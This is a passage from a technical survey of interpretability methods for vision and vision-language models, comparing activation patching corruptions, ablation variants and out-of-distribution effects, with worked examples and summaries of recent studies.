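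Selecting usable pairs also narrows the results. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* keeps only pairs for which the model answers both versions correctly, and *Grounding Isn't Knowing* keeps only those where removing the object harms the answer. Without such filters, many pairs would have no effect to restore, but filtering limits the results to images that the model handles well.

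### Cat against dog, or cat against car

The experimenter also has to choose the alternative, even if the edit itself is flawless. Suppose a model has three components with these activations:

| Component responds to | Cat image | Dog image | Car image |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A cat's face | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the corrupted image is the dog, only the cat's-face component differs from its clean value, but all three components differ when it is the car. Even the wheel component can then score well, because restoring its clean value removes evidence for "car" and so raises the cat logit minus the car logit. Someone who reported only the car experiment might include a wheel detector in the "cat circuit".

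One of Rathi and Yu's experiments tests this dependence directly. They kept the same clean photograph and changed only the wrong class that the attack aimed for. Across 256 target classes, 54 different filters had the largest effect for at least one class. The photograph, its correct label and the network stayed the same, so the target class alone accounts for the variation. When they instead kept the target class and varied the photograph, they found 87 different filters. Adversarial noise may exaggerate the effect, since the attack computes the noise separately for each target, but the same logic applies to cats, dogs and cars.

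Testing a clean image of a cat against several counterfactual images helps to show what a component carries. A component that matters against a dog, a fox and a car probably carries something specific to cats. One that matters only against the car may carry "animal", or may just suppress "car". Restoring the component in the car image and checking the logits separately would help to distinguish these cases. An animal detector should raise both the cat and dog logits, whereas suppressing "car" should mainly lower the car logit.

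## Ablation without a second image

Patching requires the researcher to choose a second image, such as a dog to contrast with a cat, and that choice affects the result. Ablation avoids this choice by running the model only on the clean image and replacing a component's output with a value that does not depend on that image. However, ablating a head removes everything it contributes about the image, such as colour, texture and position, so the result can show that the head matters but not which of these properties it carries.

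### Four replacement values

Let A(x) be a component's output for image x. Researchers mostly use one of four replacements:

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing to the residual stream? |
| Mean | average of A(x′) over a dataset | Does the model need this output to vary from image to image? |
| Resample | A(x′) for one randomly chosen image x′ | What happens if the component's output describes the wrong image? |
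| Optimal | the constant a* that harms performance least | How well could the model do without this component's information? |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last of these. They define the constant as

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over images x

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. L compares M(x, a) with M(x) rather than with the correct label, so a component that causes mistakes also counts as important.

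None of these replacements depends on x. In contrast, adding noise to an activation preserves some of its original value, and a counterfactual image usually shares at least a background with the clean one.

### A head that always outputs about 5

Zero and mean ablation can give opposite results for the same head. Suppose a head adds 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 to the logit difference on three photographs of zebras, and the rest of the network adds −3.

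| Logit difference | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Zero ablation | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Mean ablation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Zero ablation makes every answer wrong, so the head looks essential, yet mean ablation changes the logit difference by at most 0.1. Both measurements are correct because the model relies on the constant 5, but the head's output carries almost no information about the photograph. Mean ablation is therefore better for finding components that process zebras.

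*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning in language models, splits a head's output into its mean and its variation around that mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In a similar case to the example, *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports that mean ablation of the first-layer heads raised the model's mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that their outputs hardly depend on the input.

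A circuit search that uses zero ablation has to keep heads like this one. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation required larger circuits to maintain good performance. But zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the five heads that mattered most for a set of maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance fell by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between samples. The outputs of these heads presumably vary a lot with the input and have only a small constant part.

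### Missing information and false information

Now suppose another head outputs 5 for photographs with stripes and −5 for the rest, and half of the photographs have stripes. Its mean output is 0, a value it never produces. Resampling inserts a value the head does produce, but half of the time that value is wrong for the photograph. The model then receives false information about stripes, which may do more harm than receiving none.

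Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the image. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may lead the model to treat a zebra as a horse or may conflict with information from other components. They argue that only deletion reflects the component's importance, and that optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as possible.

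Let g(a) be the average loss with the component fixed at a. Zero and mean ablation each give the value of g at one point, and resampling gives an average of g over many points. None of these can be lower than the minimum of g, which is g(a*).

Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. They tested the method on GPT-2 small, with sentences like the one about John and Mary. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resampling. By their reasoning, most of the loss measured by the older methods came from spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to the ranking from patching with sentences that had different names, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero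 ablation.

These figures come from one language task. The method is also awkward to combine with some circuit searches, because the best constant for one component depends on which others the experimenter has already ablated. A search that tests edges one at a time would have to recompute the constants for every candidate circuit. Li and Janson consider this intractable for ACDC, and Vi-CD would have the same problem.

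### Averages over image tokens

Mean ablation needs no changes to run on a vision model, and Gandelsman and colleagues have applied it to layers of CLIP. But a vision transformer's components produce one vector per token, so the experimenter has to decide which tokens to average. With A_j(x) for the output at position j, the two main options are

mean per position: μ_j = average of A_j(x′) over images x′

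mean over all positions: μ = average of μ_j over positions j

Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so a mean taken separately at each position retains information about where objects usually are. Suppose a head outputs 4 on image patches belonging to an object and 0 on the background. If objects cover the central patch in 80% of photographs and a corner patch in 5%, the means are 3.2 in the centre and 0.2 in the corner. Mean ablation therefore replaces the head's output with a blurred segmentation map. For a zebra in the middle of the frame this map is nearly right, so the head may look dispensable even if it alone separates the zebra from the grass. A zebra near the edge would be a better test because the map would fit it less well.

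Averaging over all positions removes the map because every token gets the same value, which is 1.2 if objects cover 30% of image patches overall. It also removes positional information that later layers may need for other purposes. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) measured how much positional information a component can carry. In a base-sized vision transformer with a separate vector for each position, restoring only the first MLP's output brought back 80–83% of the positional structure that the corrupted run had lost in the last block. Control runs with outputs from another image, from shuffled positions and from the dataset mean indicated that this intervention restored position, not image content. Resampling from another image at the same positions therefore preserves positional information, as a mean per position does.

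The same paper also shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of an ablation's effect. In a model that encodes position within its attention blocks, zero-ablating the attention in layer 2, 3 or 4 (counting from 0) reduced the measured positional structure but changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A component that helps group image patches could likewise greatly affect the internal layout but barely affect the predicted class.

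Because sentences vary in length, Li and Janson had fewer text samples for late positions and pooled them. Photographs cut into the same grid provide a sample at every position, but a few tokens with unusually large activations can distort the average. Suppose 192 of 196 image patches have a value of 1 along some direction and the other four have 100. The average over all positions is then 3.0, three times the usual value and far below the exceptional one. Because such tokens tend to lie in uniform background, a mean per position may be most distorted where plain sky or grass is common. Averaging these tokens separately, or using a median, would reduce the problem. The class token also needs its own average because it has a different function.

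### Inserting activations into a blank image

An experimenter can also keep the activations for one part of the picture and replace those for everything else. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* to score how strongly each image patch supports a class. They argue that changing pixels measures this only indirectly. If several image patches show stripes, deleting one has little effect because the others still provide the same evidence. Pasting one image patch into an empty picture removes the surroundings that helped the model interpret it.

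The method, CAAP, runs the model on the photograph and on a blank white image, and stores both sets of activations. For each image patch, it takes the blank run and replaces the activations in the surrounding 3 by 3 block of patches with those from the photograph. It does this up to two-thirds of the way through the network, which is layer 16 in a 24-layer model. The class token gathers information from these mixed activations, and the resulting class probability is the patch's score. Replacing only one token worked worse, as did continuing into the last layers, where tokens hold more information from the rest of the image.

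CAAP uses a second image, but it is the same blank white image for every photograph. Replacing it with black, the average colour or noise made little difference to the main results.

Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with ten other attribution methods. Three use gradients (Grad-CAM, IxG+ and Libra IxG+), four use attention (Attention Rollout, Transformer Attribution, TAM and MUTEX), and three use perturbation or optimisation (RISE, ViT-CX and MDA). Like Picard and colleagues, they used the deletion test. They also used an insertion test, which starts from a blurred photograph and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so the class score should rise quickly. The combined score is the insertion result minus the deletion result. They also used the pointing game, which measures the percentage of photographs in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

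| Model | Combined score, CAAP | Combined score, best other method | Pointing game, CAAP | Pointing game, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 (ViT-CX) | 73.4 | 53.1 (ViT-CX) |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 (Libra IxG+) | 74.2 | 56.3 (Grad-CAM) |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 (ViT-CX) | 41.4 | 45.3 (ViT-CX) |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 35.8 (Libra IxG+) | 82.8 | 70.3 (Grad-CAM) |

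CAAP had the best combined score on three of the four models and the best pointing result on three. It trailed by four points on DINOv2, a gap about the size of the reported error.

A more direct test of the argument against pixels inserted the same blocks into the blank image as pixels instead of activations. Activations did better every time, though sometimes only slightly. On ViT-L/16, the deletion result was 55.6 with pixels and 42.7 with activations (lower is better). On DeiT3-L/16, it was 33.3 with pixels and 31.6 with activations. Using activations improved the insertion result by 3.9 points on ViT-L/16 and by less than one point on the other three models.

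The deletion and insertion tests change pixels, so they evaluate CAAP with the kind of intervention it was designed to replace. The pointing game avoids this, but it measures agreement with human outlines, which may differ from the regions the model uses. For circuit research, the larger limitation is that CAAP scores positions, not heads or MLP blocks. A grass token that has absorbed information about the zebra can also score well, because CAAP inserts whatever that token contains.

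### Zeroing whole circuits

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, use zero ablation both to find circuits and to test them. Their circuits consist of neurons, which are channels in convolutional networks and hidden units of the MLP blocks in transformers. The search starts from neurons whose activation on the chosen image is in the top 1% across the dataset. It sets one neuron to zero and measures how far the neurons in the next layer fall:

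sensitivity = max(0, normal activation − activation with the earlier neuron at zero)

The search keeps a connection if this drop is unusually large and the two neurons respond most strongly to many of the same images. It then repeats the procedure from the newly added neurons. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits, including ones that Kwon and colleagues associate with sky, flags and a clock.

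Setting all of the circuits' neurons to zero on 100 ImageNet photographs lowered the average logit by about 8.6 across four convolutional networks. Ablating the same number of random neurons lowered it by about 2.4, or by less than 2 when the neurons came from outside the circuits.

For transformers, they reported accuracy instead, because layer normalisation can hide changes in the logits. This operation rescales each token's vector before the next computation:

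normalised h = (h − mean of h) / standard deviation of h

The model then applies a learned scale and shift. If an ablation halves a vector from (6, 2, −8) to (3, 1, −4), the normalised vector stays the same, so the logits don't change.

| Accuracy | Intact | Circuits at zero | Random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 76.6% | 58.5% | 77.2% |
| Swin-T | 81.9% | 36.9% | 81.3% |
| CLIP-ViT | 62.2% | 23.8% | 59.8% |

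A small change in the logits affects accuracy if it reverses the order of two close classes. However, accuracy can't reveal an effect that normalisation has cancelled completely, and it doesn't reflect large changes that leave the winning class in place. Reporting the logit difference as well would show those larger changes.

The random controls match the circuits in number of neurons but not necessarily in activation. The search starts from the most active neurons, and setting these to zero changes the network more than zeroing nearly inactive ones. This difference may explain some of the gap in the table. Random neurons with similar activations would make a stricter control, and repeating the test with mean ablation would show how much of the damage comes from removing the neurons' mean activation.

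### Ablated activations are out of distribution

An ablation may put the model into a state that no photograph would produce, and that state, rather than the missing information, may cause the damage. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that CAAP's mixture of photograph and blank activations is unusual in this way, though they consider vision transformers fairly robust to it.

Grant, Han and colleagues show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how easily such states arise. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that patching coordinates can produce activations outside the natural range for almost any shape of that range except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured the effect in three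 common methods, including one that adds the average difference between two classes to an activation. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

Some of these differences are harmless. If a later weight matrix W ignores a change v, so that Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream of W is affected. Others are "pernicious", because they activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues construct an example with a unit that computes

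output = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit outputs 0 for all four. Adding the class A mean minus the class B mean to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network then answers A, as the experimenter hoped, but only because of a unit that plays no part in natural decisions.

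A change can also seem harmless in every context the experimenter tests but alter the answer in another. Whether such a change is harmful depends on what the experimenter is claiming. Producing the answer by an artificial route is acceptable evidence that someone can control the model, but not that the model normally works that way.

Their remedy applies to interventions that the experimenter trains, such as distributed alignment search. It adds a penalty during training:

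penalty = ½ · (squared distance to target) − ½ · (cosine similarity to target)

The penalty's target is the average of natural activations that have the values the intervention is meant to produce. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. On artificial data, a modified version also made the learned directions work better on classes they had not been trained on. Grant and colleagues stress that the penalty reduces all differences, harmful or not, and doesn't guarantee that every hidden pathway is gone. Zero and mean ablation have nothing to train, so they can't use the penalty directly.

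Distance from natural activations is also a poor warning sign. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which successful interventions depended on those pathways. On a task about pronouns, two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these false successes, which were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Training an intervention made the problem worse. When the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the successes on this task of distributed alignment search, which trains its intervention, relied mainly on those pathways. Optimal ablation also searches for a value that produces a desired output, so it may have the same problem, although Liu and Chen did not test it.

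They had more success with a test further downstream. It forces later neurons to stay within the range they show in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. In unmodified models, this test flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions, which is reassuring. But it often failed when every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unnatural. Resample ablation can create such combinations in an image model. A head's output from a photograph of a car is normal by itself, but it may never occur alongside the outputs of other heads that are processing a photograph of a zebra.

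## What happens to the result when only the corruption changes

Researchers have used noise, inpainting, counterfactual images and ablation to find important components, but mostly in different models performing different tasks. Their results would differ even if the choice of corruption had no effect. In language models, Zhang and Nanda kept the model, the task and the clean input fixed and changed only the corrupted input. A few later studies have done the same with images, all in vision-language models.

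### Noise and token replacement in language models

Zhang and Nanda first had GPT-2 XL complete facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". They corrupted the prompt in two separate ways: by adding noise to the vectors of the words naming the subject, and by replacing the prompt with another true fact of the same length, such as "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", whose answer is "Kyoto". They then restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time.

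The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Restoring one layer at a time gave a weak peak or none under either corruption, so the clear peak appeared only with both noise and a window of several layers.

The second comparison used GPT-2 small and the sentences about John and Mary. The experimenters either changed the second "John" to "Mary" or added noise to its vector, then restored each attention head in turn over 500 sentences. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average. In the table, 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0.

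| Measure | Corruption | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Replacement | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Logit difference | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Probability | Replacement | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Probability | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | Replacement | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
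| KL divergence | Noise | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

With the logit difference, which Zhang and Nanda recommend, the lists of heads found under the two corruptions differ by only one head, 3.0. The lists differ more on the other two measures. The cut-off may exaggerate some of these differences, because a head that scores 1.9 standard deviations under one corruption and 2.1 under the other appears in only one list.

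Head 0.10 is a more serious problem. On intact sentences it helps the model by attending from the second "John" to the first and signalling the repetition. With noise, restoring it seemed to hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention pattern largely disappears in the noisy run, and they suspect the noise breaks the head because the head takes the damaged vectors directly as input. The first layers of an image model also take damaged input directly when noise is added to the pixels.

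They also looked at the name movers, the heads that copy a name to the output. On clean sentences, these heads put 58% of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. This may only mean that the noise removed the information that identifies the correct name, which is what a corruption should do. But that doesn't easily explain why restoring the heads that steer the name movers away from the wrong name gave a recovery of 1.04 with replacement and only 0.49 with noise. The noise had apparently damaged something else that the name movers depend on.

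The error from noise varies in direction, however. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a larger language model, replacement gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same peak. In another task, GPT-2 small had to continue "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda's lists of the heads that the two corruptions found there overlap more than their description of the heads as mostly disjoint suggests. With the logit difference as the metric, three of the five helpful heads are the same.

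### Corrupting different words

In all the experiments with John and Mary above, the corruption affected the second "John". Zhang and Nanda also tried leaving that word unchanged and corrupting the first two names, either with noise or by substituting random names. When they measured the logit difference, both methods now gave the same list. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 helped, and 10.7 and 11.10 hurt.

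Only one of the helpful heads, 9.9, had appeared before. Corrupting different words therefore changed most of the list, while switching between noise and replacement changed at most one head. The model uses the second "John" to determine which name to avoid and the first two names to determine which names are available, so each corruption identifies the heads that process the information it disturbs.

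In text, a researcher can choose which word to corrupt separately from how to corrupt it. This is rarely possible with images, because changing the method usually changes what information is removed. Blurring a photograph removes its texture, for example, while inpainting removes an object. If a researcher finds different components with two image corruptions, one corruption may have disrupted the model's normal processing, or the two may have tested different properties.

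### Semantic image pairs

Golovanevsky and colleagues designed a pipeline called NOTICE to give images a counterpart to token replacement. Their semantic image pairs consist of existing photographs whose labels differ in one element, so nobody has to edit a picture. They used three collections:

| Collection | What the labels record | Example of a difference within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | a subject, a verb and an object | a child or a lady crossing a street |
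| MIT-States | an object and its state | a modern or an ancient building |
| FER-2013 | the emotion on a small greyscale face | a happy or an angry face |

Each pair became a question with two possible answers, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" For MIT-States, both answers came from the same group of states (colours, shapes or textures), and near-synonyms such as "huge" and "large" were excluded. For faces, the wrong answer came from an opposing group of emotions. Each task had 500 questions, and the correct answer came first in half of them.

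For BLIP, the researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, which were 66.1% for the faces, 44.6% for MIT-States and 16.1% for SVO-Probes. Even a wrong capital letter counted as an error, so these figures may understate how many pictures BLIP understood. Still, the comparison with noise uses SVO-Probes, so it covers only a small and possibly unusual part of that collection.

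Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that background differences within an image pair matter little because image encoders recognise objects against varied backgrounds. But a model can give the same answer for two backgrounds while its activations differ, and patching transfers those activations.

Stable Diffusion's inpainting model produced a second set of corrupted images by repainting one element of the clean photograph, for example replacing the sand under a seated man with a chair. This method puts a different object or setting in place of the original, whereas *ForAug* takes the object out and fills the hole with scenery. The results varied in quality. The model sometimes added extra fingers to a hand, and it came closer to the curated pictures when the label used a simple word such as "grass" instead of "meadow".

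### Noise and semantic pairs in BLIP and LLaVA

In BLIP, Golovanevsky and colleagues patched the encoder that combines the question with the image, restoring MLP and attention outputs for one layer and one word at a time. When they corrupted the image with noise, only the last MLP layer had a marked effect, much as Palit and colleagues had found. With semantic pairs, early and middle MLP layers mattered as well. The diffusion images gave nearly the same pattern as the curated pairs. Golovanevsky and colleagues report the same contrast between noise and semantic pairs in LLaVA, but tried diffusion images only in BLIP, on SVO-Probes.

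BLIP's design alone can't explain the contrast, because its repeated reading of the image favours late layers whether the corrupted image shows a goat or contains noise. Perhaps a restored "puppy" state survives better when later layers add coherent information about a goat than when they add values far outside their normal range. If so, the middle layers process the image in both experiments, but noise hides their contribution.

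Curated and diffusion pairs give similar results even though a diffusion image keeps much of the clean photograph's background and a curated pair doesn't, so differences in background probably don't cause the effect in the middle layers. But the evidence for this similarity is that the heatmaps look alike. Golovanevsky and colleagues call the results "highly similar" without giving a correlation or another score. It would also help to compare corruptions that lower the correct answer's probability by the same amount.

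They argue for semantic pairs partly on the grounds that the middle layers were already known to matter in language models. This is weak support, because a corruption can favour the expected layers for the wrong reason. It is also partly circular, because one of the studies they cite, Meng and colleagues' work on factual recall, used noise to find its peak in the middle layers. That peak hardly stood out when Zhang and Nanda switched to replacement. If noise gives unreliable results, that study is poor evidence for the middle layers.

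### The heads that NOTICE identifies

Golovanevsky and colleagues then used semantic pairs to rank individual heads. They also corrupted the text, by replacing both possible answers in the question with wrong ones from another question. They call a head universal if restoring it raises the logit difference by at least two standard deviations more than the average head does, consistently across the three collections. BLIP has three:

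| BLIP head | Matters when they corrupt | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | image or text | object detection: links a word to the matching image patches |
| Layer 5, head 3 | image | object suppression: attends away from the object |
| Layer 0, head 11 | text | outlier suppression |

Outliers here are uninformative image patches that receive very high attention, and outlier suppression means reducing that attention. On faces, head 3 in layer 5 also suppresses outliers and no longer attends away from an object. These functions are inferred from attention maps, so the patching results support the claim that the heads matter but don't test what they do. For example, head 0 in layer 3 links emotions to the mouth, but that doesn't prove the answer depends on information from the mouth.

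The lists of LLaVA heads that matter under both kinds of corruption are inconsistent. The main text lists seven: head 2 in layer 28, head 27 in layer 31, heads 10 and 30 in layer 18, head 24 in layer 16, head 30 in layer 21 and head 15 in layer 19. The accompanying table has head 7 in layer 28 instead of head 2, and lists head 24 in layer 16 twice. An appendix gives the number of universal heads as six. The head in layer 28 needs checking against the published code before anyone relies on it. All the heads in this group reportedly suppress outliers.

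The LLaVA results also depend on the token patched. When the experimenters patched the word for the correct answer, the largest average change in logit difference was 0.016, and no universal heads emerged. Patching the "Assistant:" marker at the end of the prompt gave changes of up to 0.4. A claim about which heads matter therefore needs to specify the position patched as well as the corruption.

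In BLIP, the logit difference changed by up to 20% under image corruption, compared with 6% under text corruption. Golovanevsky and colleagues take this to mean that BLIP relies more on the image than on the text. But they subtract the corrupted logit difference from the patched one without dividing by the full gap between clean and corrupted. If corrupting the image lowers the logit difference more than corrupting the text does, patching has more to restore, and every head can look more important.

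Neither these experiments nor the earlier noise studies of vision-language models patched the image encoder. Golovanevsky and colleagues write that head 0 in layer 3 can "segment images", but the head may only read out a division between object and background already present in the image tokens.

### Four components that add up

Four corruptions can give different results even when the patching is done correctly. Suppose, for example, that a classifier's logit for "apple" is the sum of four components' outputs. One component responds to the object's identity, one to its colour and one to the background. The fourth outputs 0 on ordinary photographs and −2 on noisy ones.

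| Component | Clean | Strong noise | Inpainting | Blur | Red tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object identity | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Object colour | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Background | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response to noise | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple logit | 6 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Restoring a component closes the gap by the difference between its clean and corrupted outputs:

share = (clean output − corrupted output) / (clean logit − corrupted logit)

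With noise, the gap is 6 − (−2) = 8, so identity gets 3/8. The other shares follow in the same way:

| Corruption | Identity | Colour | Background | Response to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Inpainting | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Blur | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red tomato | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The noise row assumes that the noise removes all information about the apple, its colour and its surroundings. Weaker noise would leave some of the colour, so the colour component's share would fall. The inpainting row assumes that the mask covers the whole apple and that the fill is neither red nor visibly artificial. For blur, the example assumes that every trace of the apple's identity disappears while the colour and background stay unchanged. This is optimistic, because a round red smudge still suggests an apple. For the tomato, the example assumes that it matches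 the apple in colour, size and position, and that the identity component does not respond to it at all.

Each result correctly measures what the restored component contributes after that corruption. Only noise preserves the true 3:2:1 ratio among the first three components, but it also attributes a quarter of the effect to a component that does nothing on ordinary photographs. Inpainting avoids that problem but misses the background, while blur and the tomato miss both the background and the colour. Identity has the largest share in every row, so its importance is the safest conclusion, although that share ranges from 0.375 to 1.

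A researcher who checks only how far the logit falls could miss a flawed inpainting. Suppose the mask misses part of the apple, so the identity component still outputs 1, and the fill's odd texture makes the fourth component output −1. The apple logit is then 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as with perfect inpainting, but the shares change to 0.4 for identity, 0.4 for colour and 0.2 for the fourth component.

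The example also assumes that the components act independently, so that their shares add up to 1. Real components use each other's outputs and often carry overlapping information, as the hallucination pathways did. When information overlaps, a corruption can change the result by disabling one route while another can still produce the answer.

### Two routes for the same answer

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* provides an example from Qwen3-VL-4B. When the model is asked a question such as which object a picture shows, the information it needs to answer can move from the image tokens directly to the final token, or first to the question's words and then to the final token.

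In both versions of the experiment, the researchers took the states of the question's words from a run on one image and inserted them at every layer of a run on another. The receiving run used a counterfactual image with a different answer in the first version and random noise in the second. The table shows how often the model then gave the answer for the image that the inserted states came from.

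| Task | Receiving image has another answer | Receiving image is noise |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition, drawn shapes | 0% | 100% |
| Object recognition, photographs | 3.3% | 81.9% |
| Spatial relations, drawn shapes | 98% | 100% |
| Spatial relations, photographs | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Position in the picture, drawn shapes | 0% | 100% |
| Position in the picture, photographs | 89.9% | 95.8% |

For spatial relations, the choice makes little difference. For object recognition, it reverses the conclusion. The counterfactual image makes the question's words look irrelevant, and the noise image makes them look sufficient. (The 100% for the position of drawn shapes is less impressive than it looks. It counts only the four permitted answers, whereas the model's first choice could be another word, such as "center", and the restoration score was just 0.08.)

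The paper proposes that the model normally reads object identity from the image tokens, while the words hold a backup copy. The image tokens override that copy when they show another object, but not when they contain noise, because noise provides no competing identity. Blocking the final token's attention to the image tokens didn't reduce recognition accuracy, which supports this account.

The researchers conclude that paired images show which route the model normally uses, while noise shows which route it could use. The claim about noise is well supported. The claim about paired images is less certain, because a run whose image tokens show a dog while its words carry information about a cat is also unnatural. The experiment shows which source the model follows when the two conflict, but on an ordinary picture they agree, and both may contribute. The study still needed both corruptions, because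 noise alone would have missed the direct route and paired images alone would have missed the backup.

### Comparisons inside an image encoder

The experiments so far all patched the part of the model that handles language. The closest direct comparison inside an image encoder comes from *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, a study of how to repair vision-language models that receive damaged photographs. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) tested the encoders of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-2B and Ovis2-4B by applying 15 standard corruptions to the same collection of real-world scenes. The corruptions included three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression.

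For each corruption, they restored one attention block or one MLP at a time, using 100 images. They measured recovery with the logit of the correct answer minus the average logit of the wrong ones. As a check, they restored the entire output of a layer, which reproduced the clean result exactly.

In Qwen2.5-VL, restoring the first MLP undid most of the damage from blur and from digital corruptions such as low contrast, but this didn't hold for every corruption. Restoring attention blocks in the middle and at the end of the encoder helped across corruptions. The pattern was broader in Ovis2, where attention blocks in the middle and MLPs near the end helped for nearly all corruptions. In InternVL3, the effects were small and spread over the middle layers, and restoring early components alone made the results worse for the smoother corruptions.

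Even with the same model and clean photographs, changing the corruption changes which component looks most important, at least in Qwen2.5-VL. Some components matter under most corruptions, which makes them better candidates for a general role in vision. No component recovered more than about half of the gap between the clean and corrupted results, except one MLP at the end of Ovis2's encoder. That MLP supplies most of its layer's output, so restoring it restores nearly everything the encoder has computed.

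Piórczyński and colleagues also measured how the corruptions move the activations. They divided the difference between each token's clean and corrupted activation into four parts:

total squared shift = part shared by all tokens + part specific to the position + part specific to the image + remainder

In an early layer, noise and low contrast had a sizeable shared part, up to 30% of the total, while JPEG compression, motion blur and elastic distortion had almost none. Noise thus shifts many tokens in a common direction, whatever they depict. A component sensitive to that direction would behave like the fourth component in the apple example.

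Another test is more reassuring about noise. The researchers moved Qwen2.5-VL's activations gradually from their noisy to their clean values, and accuracy rose roughly in proportion. If the intermediate activations had disrupted the model's processing, accuracy should have dipped along the way. The test covered one model and one kind of noise, and it moved all the visual tokens together, whereas ordinary patching mixes clean and corrupted components.

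This comparison has limited value for finding the circuit behind an object class. None of the 15 corruptions removes an object, and the models still answered many questions correctly. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 65.6% to an average of 53.3%. A component may therefore score well because it carries the effects of the corruption, even if it plays no special part in recognition. The experiment also patched whole attention blocks rather than individual heads, and the effect on the answer passed through a language model.

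*Where To Look? (2026)* compares blur with a corruption based on DDPM, a type of diffusion model, in the vision encoders of several vision-language models. It reports the correlation between causal importance and spatial alignment. The values are close to zero for both corruptions:

| Model | DDPM corruption | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 | 0.029 |
| LLaVA | 0.051 | 0.046 |
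| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 | −0.022 |

The weak relationship with spatial alignment therefore doesn't depend on one corruption. But this isn't evidence that blur and DDPM corruption identify the same causes, because two completely different rankings can each have almost no correlation with spatial alignment. Directly correlating the two sets of causal scores would show how closely they agree, and the paper warns that the choice of procedure can affect the scores.

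No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared noise, inpainting and counterfactual images inside a pure image classifier while keeping everything else the same. Żukowska and colleagues used only inpainted backgrounds for their class circuits, and Huang and Chang only removed shapes from their pictures. How much their results depend on those choices is unknown.

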